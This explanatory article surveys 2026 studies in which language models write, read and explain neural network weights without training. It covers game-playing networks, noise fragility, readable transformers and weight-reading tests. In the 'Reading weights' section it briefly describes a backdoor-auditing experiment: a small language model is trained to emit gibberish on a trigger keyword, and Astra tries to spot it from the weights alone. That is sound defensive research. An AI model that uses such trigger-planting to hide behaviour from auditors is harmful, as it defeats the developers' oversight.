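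Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, compared the inner workings of handmade and trained networks. The networks had seven or eight hidden units and classified points in a plane by quadrant. In one handmade network, each unit in the first layer detected positive x, negative x, positive y or negative y. Bleher looked for groups of interdependent units by gradually suppressing some units and checking whether others changed.

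The handmade networks had at most 23 such groups for each quadrant, including single units, and no group had more than three units. The trained networks had up to 365 groups, some with five units. The handmade network described above had the same structure for every quadrant, and only the units involved differed. A trained network with the same architecture had 24, 220, 132 and 38 groups for the four quadrants.

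Much of what makes a trained network harder to read than a handmade one may come from its random starting weights rather than from training. Untrained networks with random weights had about as many groups as trained networks, and in five of twelve comparisons they had more than the trained network with the same architecture.

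## Networks written by language models

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model can write the weights of networks far larger than Bleher's handmade ones by reasoning about what each part should do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote networks that play games, with no gradient descent at any stage, and some of them played better than trained networks.

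### Scores against trained networks

Three of the games came from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra received the rules and source code of each game and wrote all the weights in a single reply. It could not run code, play the game or find out how its network did. The trained networks learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning. PPO plays the game many times and adjusts the weights to make successful moves more likely. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the scores from the MIT report:

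| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |

The MIT report's summary mentions only the PPO networks trained for 100 million steps, which Astra's networks beat in all three games. After 500 million steps, PPO scores slightly higher than Astra in Asterix and clearly higher in Seaquest. Astra still leads in Breakout, but this may be partly because the PPO networks were weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) notes that another group's carefully tuned PPO scored 679 on MinAtar Breakout, although that group may have counted the score differently.

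For Go on a 9 × 9 board, Astra worked in a Python session and wrote a network with about 1.5 million weights. Depending on the run, it could first test its network on up to 50 batches of practice games. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, gives the share of games that the finished networks won:

| Opponent | No practice games | 50 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
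| A PPO network of the same size, trained on 20.5 million games | 26–43% | 70–79% |

Without practice games, Astra's network lost to the trained network of the same size. None of the networks looked ahead at possible moves, and Takehi and colleagues did not test them against an established Go program. Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's network won 85–94% of its games without practice, but its opponents were much weaker.

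Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, asked Astra for three more Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data, they invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. Networks that Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515.

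### Inside the Breakout network

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the MIT Breakout network are nonzero, and the first layer uses 6 of its 32 units. Two of these six track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units act as on/off switches.

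A person could write the same strategy in a few lines of ordinary code, and Maier criticises the MIT report for not comparing the networks with such code. Maier also points out that each game score came from a single written network. Goworek and colleagues addressed both criticisms. Their three Breakout runs show how much the score can vary. They also asked the same language models for Python programs, and every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs.

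Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, adds that people already knew how to turn simple programs into networks, as the hand-coded entries in AdderBoard show. Goedecke compares language models' new ability to write weights to writing machine code directly, which is impressive but rarely the best way to get a program.

In the most widely reported result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the residual stream and changed 0.016% of the weights to counteract it. The model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit reduced the repetition without adding mathematical ability, and Astra achieved almost no improvement on another small model that rarely repeats itself in this way. Honnibal (2026),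 in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, emphasises that Astra could write Python and run the model on practice problems for this task. Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have found the same fix in the same way. According to Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, a standard optimisation method achieves the same result in a few minutes and changes an eighth as many weights.

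### A controlled test on unpublished games

Breakout and Go are famous games, so Astra could have learned good strategies for them beforehand. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) instead used 20 unpublished games. In each, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and must complete levels by pressing buttons or clicking on cells. Tasks include planning a route through a maze, matching colours and timing moves. Each game has 6 to 12 levels and usually ten visual styles, which can rotate the board, redraw the objects and swap the colours without changing the rules.

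Nine language models acted as writers. For each game, a writer received the source code, from which Lehmann had removed every solver, half of the visual styles and about half of the levels, always including the last level. The writer had to set the 57,289 weights of one fixed architecture. The network detects local patterns, compares cells in the same row or column, and then applies one small filter 128 times in succession. The repeated filter can pass information across the whole grid, for example to mark every maze cell the player can reach. A memory of 64 numbers carries information from one move to the next.

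Writers had to work out the weights by design, without training, fitting or searching. They could revise their network up to three times after seeing how it did on the levels they knew. In separate runs, they wrote Python programs to play the same games or designed a network architecture of their own. The four strongest writers completed the following shares of attempts on the held-out levels:

| Writer | Weights for the fixed architecture | Network of its own design | Python program |
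|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

Repeating a fixed sequence of moves without using the screen solved less than 4%, so the written networks respond to what is on the screen. The networks did much worse on harder games. With the fixed architecture, the four writers' networks together solved 89% on the easy games, 40% on the medium ones, 27% on the hard ones and nothing on the single very hard one. The writers' Python programs solved at least 96% at every difficulty. On 25 similar public games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, no writer's weights for the fixed architecture solved more than 8%.

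The language models scored higher when they designed their own networks, mostly because they could choose the layers and connections. Their scores hardly changed when Lehmann required them to describe the fixed architecture in the new format, but rose by 29 percentage points on average when they could arrange the same operations freely.

### Why the trained networks did so badly

Lehmann also trained the fixed architecture on the levels that the writers had seen. The best method imitated a planner that always produces the shortest solution. Networks trained this way completed 95% of those levels but only 11% of attempts on the held-out ones. On the held-out levels, imitating the writers' own Python programs reached 10%, and PPO reached 8%.

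The language models that wrote networks had far more information than the trained networks did. They had each game's source code, which specifies exactly how the game works, including how its appearance can vary. The other networks were trained on 15 to 30 starting positions per game, plus variations on them. Many different strategies fit so few examples, and most of them fail on a new level. This failure is mainly what the first section calls sampling error. Lehmann therefore describes the result as a comparison of access to information, not a test of learning as such.

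In a further experiment, Lehmann included the held-out levels in the training data, and the same architecture solved 90% of the attempts on them, compared with Astra's 56%. The architecture can therefore represent good play, and gradient descent can find suitable weights when the training data include those levels.

Lehmann tried to give the learners some of the missing information by shuffling the colours in the training examples and, where a game's rules allowed it, rotating or reflecting the board. These networks solved only about 20% of the levels they trained on, so the experiment can't show how well a learner with that knowledge would do on new levels. More training might have helped.

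### Written and trained weights compared

In the networks that language models wrote for the fixed architecture, 97% of the weights are exactly zero, and 86% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks that the language models designed themselves are similar, and many of their units carry out logical operations. For example, 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) computes "not x", because it gives 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. Multiplying two values that are each 0 or 1 computes "and". In the network that Goworek and colleagues examined after PPO training, nearly all the weights were nonzero, with a median size of 0.08.

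A new visual style hurt the trained networks far more than the written ones. On familiar levels, Astra's success rate fell by 1 percentage point in an unfamiliar style, and the largest drop for any of the four main writers was 8 points. The best of the trained networks fell from 92% to 13%. Even the network trained on every level and every style fell from 90% to 26% when Lehmann shuffled the colours.

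The first layers explain much of this difference. A written network often applies the same pattern detector to many colours, so it can find an object without relying on a fixed colour or position. In the trained networks, every channel of the first layer had a different filter for each of the 16 colours. The language models had source code and instructions showing that colours would change, so this result also depends partly on the information used to make each kind of network.

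A language model that writes a network can describe what each part is for. Lehmann tested some of these explanations in five successful networks by predicting the effect of removing a part and then setting its weights to zero. Of the 17 predictions, 14 were correct. In one maze game, removing the part that marks reachable cells cut the success rate from 97% to 0%. In another network, removing a memory unit that stores a direction had no effect when a level began from its normal starting position, but halved the success rate when the starting position was altered. Nanda and colleagues had to analyze a trained network in detail before they could make predictions of this kind.

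### Sensitivity to noise

Tiny random changes to the weights ruined many of the written networks. Lehmann took 18 networks for the fixed architecture and 18 of the writers' own design, all for the same six games, and added noise to every weight. The table gives the size of the noise relative to the typical weight in the same part of the network:

| Relative noise | Fixed architecture | Writers' own designs |
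|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 95% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 31% | 72% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 44% |

A relative change of 10⁻⁷ is about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the drop in success at this noise level comes from changes to weights that were zero. When Lehmann added noise only to the nonzero weights, success fell from 51% to 45%, compared with 31% when the zeros were changed too. A zero weight blocks a signal completely, but a weight slightly above or below zero lets a little of it through. Many written networks then multiply the result by a large number or rely on two large values canceling exactly, so even a tiny signal can cause a wrong move. Switching to a less precise number format that graphics processors often use for speed changed some decisions in 11 of 60 written networks.

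Gradient descent could hardly find such weights, because its steps are usually much larger than the changes the weights can tolerate. Hahn and Rofin's steep minima for parity present a similar obstacle. But written weights don't have to be this fragile. When Lehmann asked for weights that could withstand noise, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced networks that kept most of their success at a relative noise of 10⁻³, about 10,000 times the level that had halved the success of their usual networks. Without noise, the success rates of these networks were 3 and 8 percentage points below those of the usual ones, and noise of 10⁻³ lowered each by about 7 more points. Claude Opus 5.5 did not produce weights that could withstand this noise.

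### Further training

Lehmann tested whether reinforcement learning could improve written networks by correcting the language model's mistakes. On six games, further training with PPO reduced average success on held-out levels from 50% to 1%. Most of the drop had happened by the first measurement, when PPO had changed the weights by about one part in 10,000. A random change of the same size did as much damage, so the damage did not depend on PPO moving the weights in a particularly bad direction.

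Smaller steps did less damage but brought no improvement. Networks trained by plain gradient descent with a very small step size ended at 22–25%. PPO also ruined the noise-resistant weights, because its first update to them was 10 to 100 times larger.

The cause is therefore different from that in the counting experiments, where a perfect network had a higher loss than an imperfect one. Here the first training steps destroyed the strategy, and PPO did not rebuild it, even in runs that also rewarded progress toward completing a level. Lehmann suggests repeating the test on tasks with frequent rewards, where this kind of training works well. The evidence also comes mainly from three or four games, since the written networks for the others hardly worked even before training.

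Lehmann then tested whether training could find the written solutions. Astra's architectures had solved 89% of the attempts on held-out levels with the weights Astra wrote. When trained from random weights, the same architectures solved 1%. They also solved only 1% of the levels they trained on, so sampling error can't explain the failure. In 9 of the 20 architectures, at least 99% of the weights had a slope of zero at the start, so gradient descent could not change them, as with the "dead" ReLU unit in the first section. Other runs became numerically unstable. Each run had a limit of six hours, and Lehmann does not rule out that a different training method would work.

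Writing and training can be easier to combine if training does not change the written part. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that fills large tables with statistics from a collection of texts. The tables make up 97% of the stored model and stay fixed, while gradient descent trains a network of 103 million weights that reads them. The result had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model of the same size without tables. However, the language model wrote only the program, which computed the contents of the tables from data.

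### Networks written to be readable

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues asked Claude models to write small transformers that people can understand. The models could not train anything, but they could test and revise each network 30 to 50 times. On 13 tasks with known algorithms, including multiplication and sorting, each of the 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 ended with a network that got all 2,000 new examples right. Most of the revisions were spent shrinking the networks, from about 3,400 weights to about 200 on average.

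One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which has the same greatest common divisor. From 12 and 18, it goes to (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), where it stays, and the answer is 6. Three ReLU units can carry out each step, because for numbers that are not negative

|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) and min(A, B) = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B).

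The network repeats this block 1,000 times, which is exactly the number of steps that 999 and 1 take to reach (1, 0). Larger numbers can need more steps, so the network's perfect accuracy on three-digit numbers does not extend to longer ones.

Mehta and colleagues also measured how easy the networks are to explain. Claude Opus 5.5 described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description alone. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network was again 100% accurate.

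### Tasks with no known algorithm

Four of Mehta and colleagues' tasks involved ordinary language, for which nobody can write down a complete rule. On three of them (classifying questions, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the written networks did much better than always giving the most common answer. They failed at the fourth, recognising paraphrases. The best network for reviews detects 1,515 handwritten word patterns, reverses positive evidence that comes after a word such as "not", and adds up the results.

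Handwritten digits were harder. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier without giving it any images, and compared it with two methods that did use data:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same architecture | 96.7% |

Astra gave the first layer detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink. The second layer compared their results with several imagined versions of each digit. The network scored higher than guessing would (about 10%), so the detectors capture something about how people write. But people write digits in many ways that a general description leaves out, and even simple averages of real images capture more of this variation.

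A language model can also write only part of a network, with the remaining weights fitted to data by a conventional method. To model the visual cortex, Mehta and colleagues had language models write a network that turns photographs into 9,996 features, such as edges, colour contrasts and curves. They then used ordinary regression to fit weights that predict brain recordings from these features. The network predicted brain activity better than seven existing interpretable models on people and images from a separate dataset. Similarly, the polynomial networks of Adcock and colleagues have constructed hidden layers and a trained output layer.

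### Reading weights

If a language model could predict a network's behaviour from its weights alone, developers could check an AI system for hidden behaviour without running it. In the MIT report, Astra read the weights of four trained game-playing networks and named the right game each time. Goworek and colleagues got the same result in 12 out of 12 attempts, both with Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5. When they shuffled the weights, both models did no better than guessing.

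Maier and Goedecke consider this weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. The prompt labelled the inputs as the player, moving objects, rewards or obstacles, and each first-layer weight corresponds to a known grid cell. Goedecke plotted the size of these weights with three lines of code. In the Breakout plot, the player's weights lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra usually identified where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them. The player must hit them with a separate action.

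Other mistakes came from relying on familiar examples. In Kundu's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly recognised untrained networks and found the attention heads that copy earlier text. But when Kundu asked which language each of three small language models had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated the two effects more directly. Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, and found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found which ones belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order and misidentified every pair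 of classes it interpreted. It also mistook an accurate classifier of satellite images for one of animal photographs. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, but the reordering shows that the names did not come from the weights.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a harmful language model. They trained one small model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword, and gave Astra its weights along with those of a normal model. Without running any code, Astra picked the right one in all 10 attempts. When the harmful examples came only at the end of training, it was right in 7 of 10, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or worked out what the model would do. An auditor needs to know both, so for now reading weights can at most help them choose which model to examine more closely.

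### Networks or programs in network form

Written networks are much easier to read than trained ones. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python from its weights, without running it. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

Lehmann hypothesizes that the language models first work out a program and then express it in weights. The results from different models fit this explanation but do not prove it. When a model's first network for a game solved the held-out levels in at least half of its tries, the model's first Python program did so too. The ability to write good programs also appeared before the ability to write good networks. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, models from July 2026 wrote good game-playing programs but poor networks, and Astra, released in September,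 was the first OpenAI model to write strong networks.

To measure the effect of the network format, Lehmann also compared the writers' own networks with Python programs that had the same limits on loops and computation. The Python programs solved 91% of the attempts on held-out levels, and the networks solved 79%. The Python programs had a wider choice of operations, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Without a graphics processor, the networks took about 36 milliseconds per move, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for an ordinary Python program.

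The argument for calling these written networks networks in the full sense is that they use the same operations as trained networks, run without the language model and can handle positions that the writer never saw. Their resemblance to programs may also come partly from the experiments, because the writers were not allowed to fit weights to data and the games had exact rules. Lehmann acknowledges that writers might do worse on any harder output format, even if they did not start from a program. The noise-resistant weights show that at least some of the fragility comes from how the writers usually design networks.

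The evidence so far favours the first reading. Astra's digit classifier and the network for film reviews had no exact algorithm to copy, yet both use explicit rules to combine features that a language model chose and could describe. Lehmann found the same kind of weights in 21 of Mehta and colleagues' language networks, where 99% were exactly zero and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. No language model in these studies wrote a network that performed nearly as well as a trained one on a task like recognising digits, where the useful details are in the data and nobody can state them as rules.
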